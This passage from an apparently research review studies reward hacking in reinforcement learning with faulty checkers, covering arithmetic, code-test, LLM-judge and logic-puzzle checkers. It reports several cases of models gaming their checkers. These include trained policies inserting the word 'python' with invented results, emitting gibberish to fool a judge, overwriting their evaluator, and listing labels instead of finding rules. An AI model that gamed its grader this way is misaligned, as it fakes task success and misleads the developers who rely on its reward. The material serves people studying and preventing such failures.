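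Whether the loss counts as hacking can also depend on the starting policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies to checkers whose scores correlate with the intended reward on a reference policy's outputs. Such a checker is hackable if the policy that maximizes its score is worse than the reference policy under the intended reward. If we ignore the correlation requirement, full optimization would lower the true value of a reference policy at the equal split from 5.48 to 4.47. But even full optimization would slightly improve a reference policy with efforts of 0.5, 0.5 and 9, from 4.41 to 4.47.

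Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an agent that the reward only partly controls as maximizing a mixture of the evaluator's score (weight λ) and the true objective (weight 1 − λ). With λ = 0.5, the agent in the example would spend 4.44, 4.44 and 1.11 units, for a true value of 5.27. The 1.11 units for safety are still less than its best share, but well above zero.

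Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is not a "correctable bug", but their proof also depends on a fixed budget of effort. Accuracy and safety may compete for space in a reply of limited length, but a model can improve at both over a whole training run, and rewarding one may even improve the other.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports the philosopher Neth's objection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only rewards that leave attributes out. A reward can include every attribute and still be too simple. Cross and colleagues examined rewards that are correct except in a few states of the world. In one example, a railway junction has two switches, and therefore four possible settings. The agent values three settings as people do, at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The fourth makes two trains collide and is worth 0 to people, but the agent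 values it at 1.0. With unlimited optimization, the agent is certain to choose the collision.

One proof shows that if people regard no state as perfect, a single misvalued state can be enough to cause the worst outcome. If people do regard some states as perfect, the worst outcome becomes certain only when the errors outnumber those states. The second case is relevant to checkers that score answers 0 or 1, because every right answer already gets the maximum score. A single false positive only ties with the right answers, and optimization could end at either.

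Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also looked at two remedies. One is to have the optimizer leave the omitted attributes unchanged, so that any increase in the reward is a real improvement. The other is for people to keep updating the reward to cover the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement as long as the optimizer wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond.

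### Incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem in contracts, which also reward people according to terms written in advance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that leaving terms out is normal. Drafters can't foresee every circumstance, and covering even the foreseeable ones may cost more than it is worth. They also leave out what a court couldn't verify, or plan to renegotiate once they know more. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves open what happens if the peas are rotten or a hurricane destroys the crop.

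Reward designers leave gaps for most of the same reasons that contract writers do. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies this comparison to language models, for which a complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every possible pair of prompt and output.

Economics also has a version of the omitted-attribute problem. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that strong rewards for a measurable task can draw effort away from one that is hard to measure. Paying teachers a fixed salary may therefore be better than paying them by their students' test scores. For a checker, this would mean giving less weight to a criterion that is easy to check, or dropping it, when an important one is missing.

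Contracts work despite their gaps because courts and social norms fill many of those gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays for each box carried across a room. If a vase later stands in the way, the worker walks around it, although the contract has no term about vases. A worker who broke the vase could lose money, the job or a good reputation. A robot with the same reward and no penalty for breakage would ignore the vase.

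Courts fill gaps in contracts in a similar way. Justia's *Murr v. Midland National Life Ins. Co* (2014) summarizes a dispute over an annuity contract that gave no interest rate for the period after the insurer stopped offering new certificates. The trial court supplied a reasonable term, and the appeals court upheld the decision. Unilex's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues* reproduces a set of international contract principles that base such terms on the parties' intention, the purpose of the contract, good faith and reasonableness.

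A checker's default verdict also fills gaps, but it treats all unforeseen cases alike, whatever the purpose of the task. Writing the missing norms into the checker would still leave gaps, because norms depend on context. Breaking the vase may be right if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building systems that can work out what the surrounding norms require. A language model acting as judge might do some of this, but it would make errors of its own.

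### From possible to actual exploitation

These results show that a gap can be exploited, but not that a given training run will exploit it. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", since their definition requires only that two policies be ranked in the wrong order. The theorems about omitted attributes and misvalued states assume that optimization continues to its limit, but a real run stops after a finite number of updates. The model also learns from its own outputs, so Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable only if the model can produce its trigger, the feature that causes the wrong verdict, often enough for training to reinforce it.

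Zhang's experiment shows that errors a checker misses may not become more common, even when they are regularly rewarded. The rate of false positives in the main model's outputs did not rise over 400 training steps. On exercises outside the training set, the model finished only 0.20 percentage points behind an otherwise identical model trained on the larger test suite. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes, so training seems to have rewarded existing errors without teaching the model to make them more often. Doubling the number of steps did not raise the rate either, though these were small models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

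## How training finds a gap

In Zhang's experiment, training rewarded wrong programs for hundreds of steps without making them more common. Other gaps have ruined a model's accuracy in about as many steps. The outcome depends on how often the policy produces outputs that exploit the gap, whether those outputs get higher rewards than its other outputs, and whether updates from other prompts make them more or less likely.

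### The filter result

Many training algorithms maximize average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a policy π and a starting model π₀, it is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where the sum runs over all outputs y to the prompt x. The divergence is zero if the two are identical, and it grows as the policy shifts probability toward outputs that the starting model rarely produced. If the penalty has weight β, the best possible policy gives each output with reward r a probability proportional to

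π₀(y|x) · e^(r/β)

The formula is standard, and *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) works out what it implies for false positives, the accepted wrong answers that Li and colleagues call leaks. All accepted outputs have a reward of 1, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. It removes rejected outputs but leaves the mix of accepted ones unchanged, so the odds between a right answer and a leak stay as they were in the starting model.

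Suppose the starting model gives the right answer with probability 0.10 and a leak with probability 0.02. With β = 0.5, the trained policy gives the right answer 42 percent of the time, the leak 8 percent and rejected answers 50 percent. As β approaches zero, the rejected answers disappear, and the right answer's share approaches 0.10 / 0.12 = 83 percent and the leak's 17 percent, the same five-to-one ratio as in the starting model.

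On a harder prompt, the starting model might give the right answer with probability 0.001 and the leak again with probability 0.02. In the same limit, the leak's probability ends at 0.02 / 0.021, or about 95 percent. The acceptance rate climbs from 2.1 percent to 100 percent while accuracy rises from 0.1 percent to only about 5 percent, so a developer who watched only the reward would wrongly think the model had learned to solve the prompt.

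Averages over several prompts can also be misleading. In the starting model, leaks make up 28 percent of all accepted outputs to these two prompts. After training they make up 56 percent, even though the odds on each prompt have not changed. The share rises because the hard prompt now contributes as many accepted outputs as the easy one. Li and colleagues therefore compute the leak's share for each prompt before averaging.

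Real training takes many small steps, and its result differs from the filter's even on a single prompt. Each time the policy samples an accepted output, training makes that output more probable, so the more probable of two accepted outputs pulls further ahead of the other. With plain gradient steps and no penalty, the leak would end below 17 percent on the easier prompt and above 95 percent on the harder one. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency among right answers in *Rate or Fate?*. In their model, the right answer that starts out most probable eventually takes all the probability.

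### Producing the trigger

Under the formula, an output that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Rad and colleagues treat this as a limit on what models can learn, since training can't reinforce a right answer that the policy never gives. For the same reason, training can't exploit a gap in the checker that the policy never reaches.

Language models rarely rule out an output completely, so the length of training matters. If a trigger appears in one output out of 10,000, a group of 16 outputs has a 0.16 percent chance of containing it, but it would turn up about 530 times in the 5.3 million outputs that DeepSeek scored to train R1-Zero, even if training never made it more likely. A trigger that appears in one output out of 100 million would have only a 5 percent chance of turning up in that many outputs. Luck can therefore decide whether training finds a rare trigger. Gupta and Joshi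 cite an experiment in which 5 of 10 otherwise identical runs against the same judge collapsed, mostly into empty replies.

In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments with sums, the checker accepted any output that contained the word "python". A small model already tuned to follow instructions never produced this word and learned about as well as with a perfect checker. Two models without such tuning did produce it, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

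### Planted faults in an arithmetic checker

Egashira and colleagues trained the two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums of three to six decimal numbers for 500 steps, with 64 prompts per step and four outputs per prompt. They planted a different fault in the checker for each run.

Some faults were random, so the checker reversed a share of its verdicts by chance, regardless of the output. Others were systematic and depended on features of the output, such as whether it contained a certain word. Training can teach a policy to seek out or avoid systematic faults, but random faults have no pattern to learn. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 new sums.

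| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No fault | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
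| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues sort the results into delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, although OLMo finished 13.5 points behind when the checker rejected half of its correct answers at random.

Accuracy plateaued with both the 10 percent tolerance and the keyword "Certainly". With the tolerance, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all outputs to a prompt then received the same reward, which left the models little to learn from. Accuracy did not fall, because an approximate calculation is still close to a correct one. With the keyword, the models learned to open with "Certainly!" and then mostly reasoned correctly.

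The word "python" led to collapse. The models replaced their usual solutions with Python code, which they could not run, followed by an invented result. For the sum whose answer is 79.637, one model's "output" was about −33.05. Training rewarded this behavior on every prompt, and the models lost the ability to do the sums step by step.

These are artificial faults in a single task. The pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a larger model, OLMo3-32B.

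### Conditional advantage

To explain why one keyword was so much worse than another, Egashira and colleagues introduced the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over all outputs y that contain t

Here A* is the advantage an output would have if the oracle assigned the rewards. C(t) is positive if outputs with the trigger do better than average on the real task, and negative if they do worse. Suppose two of eight outputs are right, so right outputs have an advantage of +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. If three outputs contain the trigger and one of them is right, C(t) is (1.73 − 0.58 − 0.58) / 3 = +0.19. If all three are wrong, it is −0.58.

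The researchers then trained OLMo with 51 different three-word phrases as triggers, one per run. They measured each phrase's frequency and conditional advantage in the starting model. Four of the runs show the range of outcomes:

| Trigger phrase | Frequency at the start | C(t) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
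| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to produce plateaus even when they were fairly rare, because the policy learned them along with correct reasoning. Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse. For example, the model trained on "reason step by" kept repeating its instructions instead of answering. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage usually faded and did no harm.

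A likely reason such phrases fade is that a trigger's advantage shrinks as the policy improves. When the checker accepts 20 percent of outputs, an output with the trigger earns 0.8 more than average. When it accepts 90 percent, the advantage is only 0.1. A rare trigger therefore has to spread before correct answers become common.

Whether a model learns to use a trigger also depends on how the trigger's reward compares with the reward for a right answer. When the checker accepted outputs with "python" only 80 percent of the time, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely. At 50 percent, the models did not exploit the fault. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but C(t) depends on the oracle's verdicts, not on how often the checker rewards the trigger. A simpler explanation is that a wrong output with the trigger earned 0.5 on average, while a right answer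 always earned 1.

Conditional advantage is hard to use as a warning, because a developer needs an oracle and must already know the trigger to compute it.

### Why error rates before training mislead

Egashira and colleagues also tested a checker with half the tolerance interval, which accepted wrong answers only if they were slightly too high or, in another version, only if they were slightly too low. This checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than the two-sided one, yet it did more harm, especially to OLMo. The researchers suggest that the models learned from it to consistently overestimate or underestimate, whereas accepting errors in both directions doesn't push the policy either way.

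A better starting model did not always help. The instruction-tuned model that never wrote "python" collapsed at nearly every tolerance the researchers tried and plateaued only at 0.01 percent. They think the model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding such answers did little to improve it.

By contrast, one checker that started with an error rate near 100 percent only delayed learning. It rejected every right answer written in English, so at first almost nothing earned a reward. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then received useful rewards and improved at arithmetic. A policy can get around false negatives this way only if the checker accepts some form of the right answer. If the checker rejects every answer in a field, the policy learns nothing about that field.

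### Alternating with an oracle

If a perfect checker is too expensive to use at every step, developers might use it for only some of them. Egashira and colleagues tested this by switching between the faulty checker and a perfect one. With the perfect checker on one step in ten, the runs that had reached a plateau mostly recovered and looked like delayed learning. The "python" run still collapsed, though slightly more slowly. Preventing the collapse required the perfect checker on every second step.

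In most cases the policy kept using the trigger even when accuracy recovered. It learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, which passed both checkers. The faulty checker then accepted every output and no longer influenced training, so all further improvement came from the oracle steps. The policy would presumably still exploit the fault if the oracle steps stopped.

### How one prompt affects another

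All these faults applied to every prompt. Many real gaps are narrower. For example, the tests for a single exercise might miss a certain bug. To find out how a gap's breadth matters, Li and colleagues built an environment small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer.

The prompts were the 64 multiplications of two numbers from 2 to 9, and the possible answers were the 100 two-digit strings from 00 to 99. The policy was a tiny language model with about 100,000 parameters. For each prompt, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer, the leak. The researchers varied the leak's universality, meaning the share of prompts for which the checker accepted the same wrong answer. It ranged from 1/64, where each prompt had a different leak, to 1, where all prompts had the same one. The checker's false positive rate was the same at both extremes.

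At the start of training, leaks made up about 13 percent of accepted outputs. After training, they averaged 2.5 percent with separate leaks and 16 percent with a shared one. Accuracy was 97 percent with separate leaks and 84 percent with a shared one.

This happens because the policy uses the same parameters for every prompt. Suppose the string 37 is a leak on 7 × 8, and the policy sometimes also gives it on 6 × 9, where the checker rejects it. The update that makes 37 less likely on 6 × 9 also makes it somewhat less likely on 7 × 8. If the checker accepts 37 on both prompts, each update that reinforces it on one also reinforces it on the other.

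A simplified version of Li and colleagues' formula shows when the leak gains. Let V be the share of outputs that the checker accepts, and suppose that V and the probability of the leak are the same on every prompt. Each prompt that accepts the leak pushes it up in proportion to its advantage, 1 − V, and each prompt that rejects it pushes it down in proportion to V. If U is the leak's universality, the net push is proportional to

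U(1 − V) − (1 − U)V = U − V

The leak therefore becomes more common if the share of prompts on which the checker accepts it exceeds the policy's overall acceptance rate. If the policy passes half the time, a leak accepted on 16 of the 64 prompts becomes less common, and one accepted on 48 becomes more common. Once the policy passes 90 percent of the time, even the leak accepted on 48 prompts starts to become less common, because 48 of 64 is only 75 percent.

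The full formula weights each prompt by how likely the policy is to give the leaked answer there and by how strongly an update on one prompt affects another. A prompt that rejects the wrong answer provides no correction if the policy never gives that answer there. In a separate experiment, where the starting model gave the same wrong string about equally often on all prompts, training suppressed the string even when half of the prompts accepted it. The formula covers only part of the influence between prompts, and Li and colleagues found that the rest was about as large.

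They confirmed the role of shared parameters by giving each prompt its own copy of the model. The breadth of the leak then made almost no difference.

The outcome also depends on the size of each update, and it varies widely between runs. With a shared leak, the ten runs averaged 16 percent but ranged from 2 to 56 percent, and the median was below the starting value. When the researchers tripled the update size, the shared leak grew by 60 percentage points on average, while separate leaks still shrank. With even larger updates, separate leaks grew too.

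A stronger KL penalty did not solve the problem, because it pulled the policy back toward the filter result, which also undid the suppression of narrow leaks. With separate leaks, a large penalty reduced accuracy from 98 to 82 percent.

### Two patches of equal size

Li and colleagues then asked which errors a developer should fix first. They gave every prompt two leaks, one shared by all 64 prompts and one of its own. One patch removed the shared leak, and the other removed the 64 separate ones. Each patch eliminated 64 wrong verdicts, so the two would be equally good if judged only by the number of errors they removed.

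With the standard update size, removing the shared leak led to 98.7 percent accuracy and removing the separate ones led to 90.9 percent, a difference of about 8 points. With updates three times as large, the difference was 38 points. The checker accepted at least 97 percent of outputs in every case, so the difference would not have shown up in the reward.

With the larger updates, sharing parameters across prompts accounts for about 32 of the 38 points. The other 6 appeared even when each prompt had separate parameters, because the starting model did not produce both kinds of leak equally often. With the standard updates, sharing accounts for only about 2 points, which is within the margin of error. The researchers also planted the leaks during the model's initial training, so the policy did not have to discover them. The experiment supports fixing errors that the policy repeats across many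 prompts, but the size of the benefit in a large language model is unknown.

### The case for tolerating errors

Other researchers have concluded that training tolerates a faulty checker well. Rad and colleagues provide the theory. They describe a checker by Youden's index, J, which is the share of right outputs it accepts minus the share of wrong outputs it accepts. If it accepts 90 percent of right outputs and 30 percent of wrong ones, J is 0.6, and a right output earns 0.6 more on average. They derive how the probability p of a wrong output changes over time:

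dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the size of the updates and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything apart from J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines whether wrong outputs become rarer or more common. Wrong outputs eventually take over if J is negative and disappear if it is positive, in which case the checker's errors only slow the decline. When the researchers randomly flipped verdicts on Python exercises, training switched from learning to unlearning at J = 0, as predicted.

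In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for a random 40 percent of mathematics questions. The model Qwen-2.5-7B still improved from 5 to 72 percent on a standard test, compared with 76 percent when all rewards were correct. When they reversed the rewards for 50 percent of questions, the rewards carried no information and training failed.

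Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a similar experiment on programming exercises. When they reversed all verdicts in a random 20 percent of groups, the average result was within 1 point of training without errors, although the confidence interval includes a loss of almost 3 points. Reversing a whole group turns each advantage A into −A, so on average the policy still gets 0.8A − 0.2A = 0.6A, a weaker signal in the right direction. Reversing verdicts on individual outputs was more harmful. A rate of only 10 percent lowered Qwen3 8B's best score from 0.90 to about 0.86.

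These studies reversed verdicts at random, so there was nothing for the policy to exploit. Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments "do not model persistent verifier blind spots". They also tried a small language model as the judge, whose errors need not be random. The policy's score peaked at 0.70 and then declined while the judge's rewards kept rising. They ran this experiment only once and don't claim to know the cause.

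Lv and colleagues also tried a very coarse rule that rewarded the model for using 40 stock phrases, such as "First I need to", regardless of its answer, and penalized repetition. Accuracy reached 70 percent, almost as high as with correct rewards. It later fell because the model kept revisiting its own reasoning, in new words that avoided the repetition penalty, until it ran out of space before giving an answer.

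Youden's index (J) can't detect this kind of failure. The checker that accepted "python" also accepted every right answer, so its J was 1 minus its false positive rate and could never be negative. Rad and colleagues' equation would therefore have predicted learning throughout training, but the models collapsed. Wrong outputs passed only if they contained the trigger, and those always passed, so the policy could raise its reward by adding the trigger to its wrong outputs. The equation misses this because it treats all wrong outputs as equally likely to pass.

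### Does the kind of error explain the disagreement?

In a synthesis of 58 studies published in October 2026, Gupta and Joshi argue that most of the disagreement disappears once the errors are sorted by type. Random errors mostly slow learning. False positives that the policy can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that the policy can't trigger reduce accuracy gradually or have little effect, as with Zhang's leaky test suites.

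Egashira and colleagues provide good support for this because they compared different errors on the same task with the same models. Qwen lost 3 points when the checker accepted half of all wrong answers at random, but 85 when it accepted a keyword that was rare at first. The synthesis also cites natural cases, including a logic checker whose flaw let models list answers instead of finding the rule.

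But random errors can do serious damage. Gupta and Joshi themselves report losses of up to 30.7 points in one study, which used a fixed amount of training and a KL penalty. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 30 percent of questions, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed, even though J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning at that value. Systematic errors without a trigger can also lower accuracy. In another study in the synthesis, researchers replaced correct answer keys with the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10 percent of the keys and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them.

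The category of exploitable errors also has a weakness, because it is hard to tell whether the policy can reach the trigger until after a collapse. In the multiplication experiments, the same leak can grow or shrink depending on the size of the updates. The type of error therefore narrows down the possible outcomes, but predicting the result also requires knowing the policy and the training setup. Gupta and Joshi accept much of this and list the starting model, the length of training and the strength of the penalty as further factors.

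Some of the apparent tolerance may be specific to one family of models. Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. One of these, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on a mathematics test when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 with correct ones. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could also complete more than half of the test's questions when given the first 60 percent of each, which suggests that it had seen them before. If a model already knows how to solve a test, its score can rise with almost any reward, so the score shows little about the checker.

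### A general habit of pleasing the grader

So far, each exploit has depended on a specific trigger that the policy found by chance. Training might also teach the policy a more general habit of working out what the grader will reward and doing that.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known case in which an agent learned the wrong goal. The agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Nobody could have noticed this without moving the coin. According to Apollo Research's summary of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reward-seeking in language models is hard to measure for the same reason. When the grader rewards the intended behavior, a model that pursues the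 grader's approval behaves exactly like one that pursues the intended goal.

The researchers therefore trained models on artificial documents stating that the grader favors one behavior and that users or developers want another, then counted how often the models chose each. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run without safety training. Later versions more often chose the behavior the grader favored.

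One conjectured reason is that satisfying the grader earns a reward on every prompt, even though the behavior that satisfies it differs between prompts. This would resemble the effect of universality in the multiplication experiments, where a wrong answer could spread if it earned a reward on enough prompts.

If such a habit forms, a policy could exploit a gap on purpose without first finding it by accident. It could infer from what it knows about checkers that a keyword or a hard-coded answer would pass. Estimates of the risk based on how often the starting model produces a trigger would be too low. The evidence for the habit comes from one training run and from beliefs that researchers implanted, so it is still unclear how much of the exploitation in ordinary training the habit explains.

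## Checkers for answers, programs, logic and proofs

Egashira and colleagues planted faults in their checker to study them, but the checkers that developers use for mathematics, code, logic puzzles and proofs have unintended faults. Each checker tests something a program can decide, such as whether two expressions are equal, and developers treat the result as evidence that the model did the task. How easily a policy can exploit a checker depends largely on how much of the task its test leaves out.

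### Matching an answer to a key

An answer checker tests only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. It extracts the answer from the output, usually by looking for a marker that the prompt asks for. It then normalizes the text, for example by removing spaces and formatting commands. Finally, it tests whether the result equals the answer key by comparing strings, comparing numbers within a tolerance, or using a computer algebra program.

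*From Accuracy to Robustness* tested three widely used checkers of this kind on the outputs of a strong reasoning model. More than 99 percent of the answers they accepted were right, but they accepted only about 86 percent of right answers on average, and 78 percent on one of the harder mathematics sets. Typical misses are "180 minutes" when the key has "3 hours", or 0.5π when it has 90°. The checkers rejected more right answers from stronger models, which solve harder questions that have more complicated answers.

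Many of these errors have trivial causes. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 answer keys in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a period or a line break, and ran the rewrites through four checker configurations. The most lenient accepted 95.2 percent of them and the strictest 53.8 percent. Two of the configurations were settings of the same popular library, and they disagreed on half of the rewrites. With the library's default settings, 93 percent of the wrong rejections came from whitespace and punctuation. Xin did not train a model, and real outputs don't contain all these variations equally often, so the percentages don't predict how much reward a policy would lose.

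The audit also explains the off-by-one error that Gupta and Joshi mention. One configuration accepts any number within 0.01 percent of the key, so 10,001 passes when the key is 10,000. In Xin's tests, this checker accepted an answer that was off by one for all 206 keys of 10,000 or more, and for none of the 1,081 smaller keys. A policy would gain little from this gap, since its answer must already be nearly right.

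Matching becomes less reliable when answers are matrices, sets or piecewise functions. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) collected 168 answers on which the same library and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed. Human judges found that o3 was right in 94 percent of cases. The researchers concluded that training on such problems needs a strong language model as the checker.

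That choice has its own risks, as the training runs in *From Accuracy to Robustness* show. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics questions, using either rules alone or rules followed by a small language model that rechecked rejected answers. At regular intervals, they also used GPT-4o as the oracle to grade outputs to 1,000 training questions.

| Checker | Best average accuracy on six tests | Training reward against the oracle |
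|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 | |
| Rules only | 55.0 | Stayed close |
| Rules, then a general language model | 57.3 | Stayed close |
| Rules, then a model fine-tuned for checking | 55.6 | Far above it from about step 450 |

The 2.3-point difference between the second and third rows roughly measures how much the rules' false negatives lowered the score. On general science questions, where the rules accepted only 47 percent of correct answers, the difference was 3.6 points. The second check lengthened training by about a quarter.

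The fine-tuned checker had been more accurate on a fixed set of answers than the general model it came from. During training, however, the policy learned to earn reward by answering with a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish. The reward rose sharply while the oracle's score fell steeply. The general model accepted 24 percent of empty or single-symbol answers in a separate test, but the policy never exploited this weakness. The researchers suspect that the policy was too weak to do so. Another model-based checker, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, stayed within 0.004 of the oracle throughout training.

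### Format and instructions

Checkers for instructions about form leave even more unchecked. A word-counting function gives a repetitive reply the same reward as an informative one of equal length. The stock-phrase rule that eventually lowered accuracy in Lv and colleagues' experiment also checked form.

Learning to satisfy a format rule can also be harmless. Gupta and Joshi mention policies that learned to add the formatting command an answer checker looks for. The command only helped the checker find the answer, which still had to match the key. The danger is greatest when the reward measures only form.

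### Tests for programs

A test suite checks a program's output on only a few inputs. In the study of leaky tests, Zhang fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before training. The two models in each pair trained on the same 250 exercises with the same random seeds, but one was rewarded by the original tests and the other by the much larger set of additional tests.

The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward, but the extra reward was almost no indication of ability. The upper confidence bound on the gap between the two models on new exercises was 0.75 points, and Zhang had decided in advance to accept any loss below 1.5 points. Both models had improved by 2 to 3 points on new exercises of the same kind, so the gap wasn't small simply because neither had learned anything.

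The false positives probably failed to spread because training rarely favored them. Buggy code gets all of the positive advantage only when every accepted program in the group is wrong, which happened in 12 to 14 percent of groups with an accepted program, depending on the model. The bugs also had little in common. On one exercise that kept producing them, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the policy had no single trick to repeat.

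A narrower comparison gives weak evidence of damage. On 47 new exercises whose original tests were leaky, the model trained on the original tests did 1.6 points worse. But Zhang made this comparison after seeing the data, five exercises account for most of the difference, and the result did not clearly hold for two other models.

Zhang also found a way to predict, with little computation, where tests would reward wrong code. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each exercise. Zhang defined an exercise's leakiness as the share of programs passing the original tests that failed the additional ones. If 10 of the 16 pass the original tests and 4 of those fail the additional ones, the leakiness is 40 percent. Zhang used this measure to flag 77 of the 250 training exercises. During training, 45.9 percent of the rewarded programs on those exercises were false positives, compared with 2.1 percent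 on the others.

The audit shows where faulty programs will earn reward, but not whether the policy will get worse. It also requires better tests than those used for training, and even these have faults. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that the additional tests rejected in the main experiment. The share that appeared to have real bugs fell from 69 to 48 percent as Zhang found more cases where the tests or their inputs were at fault.

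Larger programming tasks give a policy more ways to exploit gaps in the tests. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, in which an automated attacker found a wrong repair that passed the tests for 28.5 percent of the sampled tasks. Running a model's code can also give the model access to the tests. In one experiment they describe, where the policy could overwrite its evaluator, the small model Phi-4-mini ended up doing so in 99.9 percent of its outputs and solved 1.2 percent of the problems. In another, with an editable test program, only two of eight models learned to cheat without first training on examples of cheating.

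### Logic puzzles and the renaming test

Some checkers test only whether an answer fits the given examples, even though the task is to find a rule behind them. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and must write a short logical rule that explains the difference. In their simplest example, train0 is eastbound and has a red car, and train1 is westbound and has a blue car. The table compares a real rule with an output that only lists the labels. The symbol ":-" means "if".

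| | Rule | List of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Output | `eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).` | `eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).` |
| Meaning | A train is eastbound if it has a red car | train0 is eastbound and train1 is westbound |
| Original puzzle | Both trains get the right label | Both trains get the right label |
| Same puzzle with new names | Both trains get the right label | The eastbound train gets no label |

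The ordinary checker, which Helff and colleagues call extensional, applies the output to the original trains and compares the labels. It accepts both outputs. It can't check for a match with one particular form of the rule, because the same rule can be written in many ways.

Their remedy, isomorphic verification, renames every object and checks the same output again. Here train0 becomes t1, train1 becomes t2, and their cars become c1 and c2, while colors and other attributes stay the same. The rule still works because t1 has a red car, but the list fails because it mentions only train0 and train1. The test also catches lists disguised as rules. GPT-5 once wrote that a train is eastbound if it has car0_1 or one of several other named cars, which fails after renaming because no car has those names anymore.

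Helff and colleagues gave a range of models 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty, with 250 puzzles in each group of five levels. They counted an output as a shortcut if it passed the ordinary check but failed after renaming.

| Model | Shortcuts, levels 1–5 | Levels 6–10 | Levels 11–15 | Levels 16–20 | Solved with a real rule, levels 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
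| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |

More than 90 percent of the shortcuts were in the harder half of the puzzles. The ordinary checker would have reversed the ranking of some models. On the hardest group, it would have credited GPT-5 nano with solving about 77 percent of the puzzles and GPT-5 with about 50 percent, although GPT-5 nano found a real rule for only 3 percent.

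More reasoning effort led GPT-5 mini to take more shortcuts, and Helff and colleagues suggest that models may spend the extra computation on finding ways around the task. But with more effort, the model also found real rules for 44 percent of the hardest puzzles, up from 8 percent. The extra effort seems to have helped it produce outputs the checker would accept, whether shortcuts or real rules.

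The eight models that had not trained with verifiable rewards took no shortcuts, so the researchers blamed training with such rewards. This comparison is at best suggestive, because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo models that did train with verifiable rewards took no shortcuts either. OLMo-3 32B and OLMo-3.1 make a better comparison, because OLMo-3.1 had the same training setup but more reinforcement learning. The number of shortcuts rose from 0 in OLMo-3 32B to 13 in OLMo-3.1.

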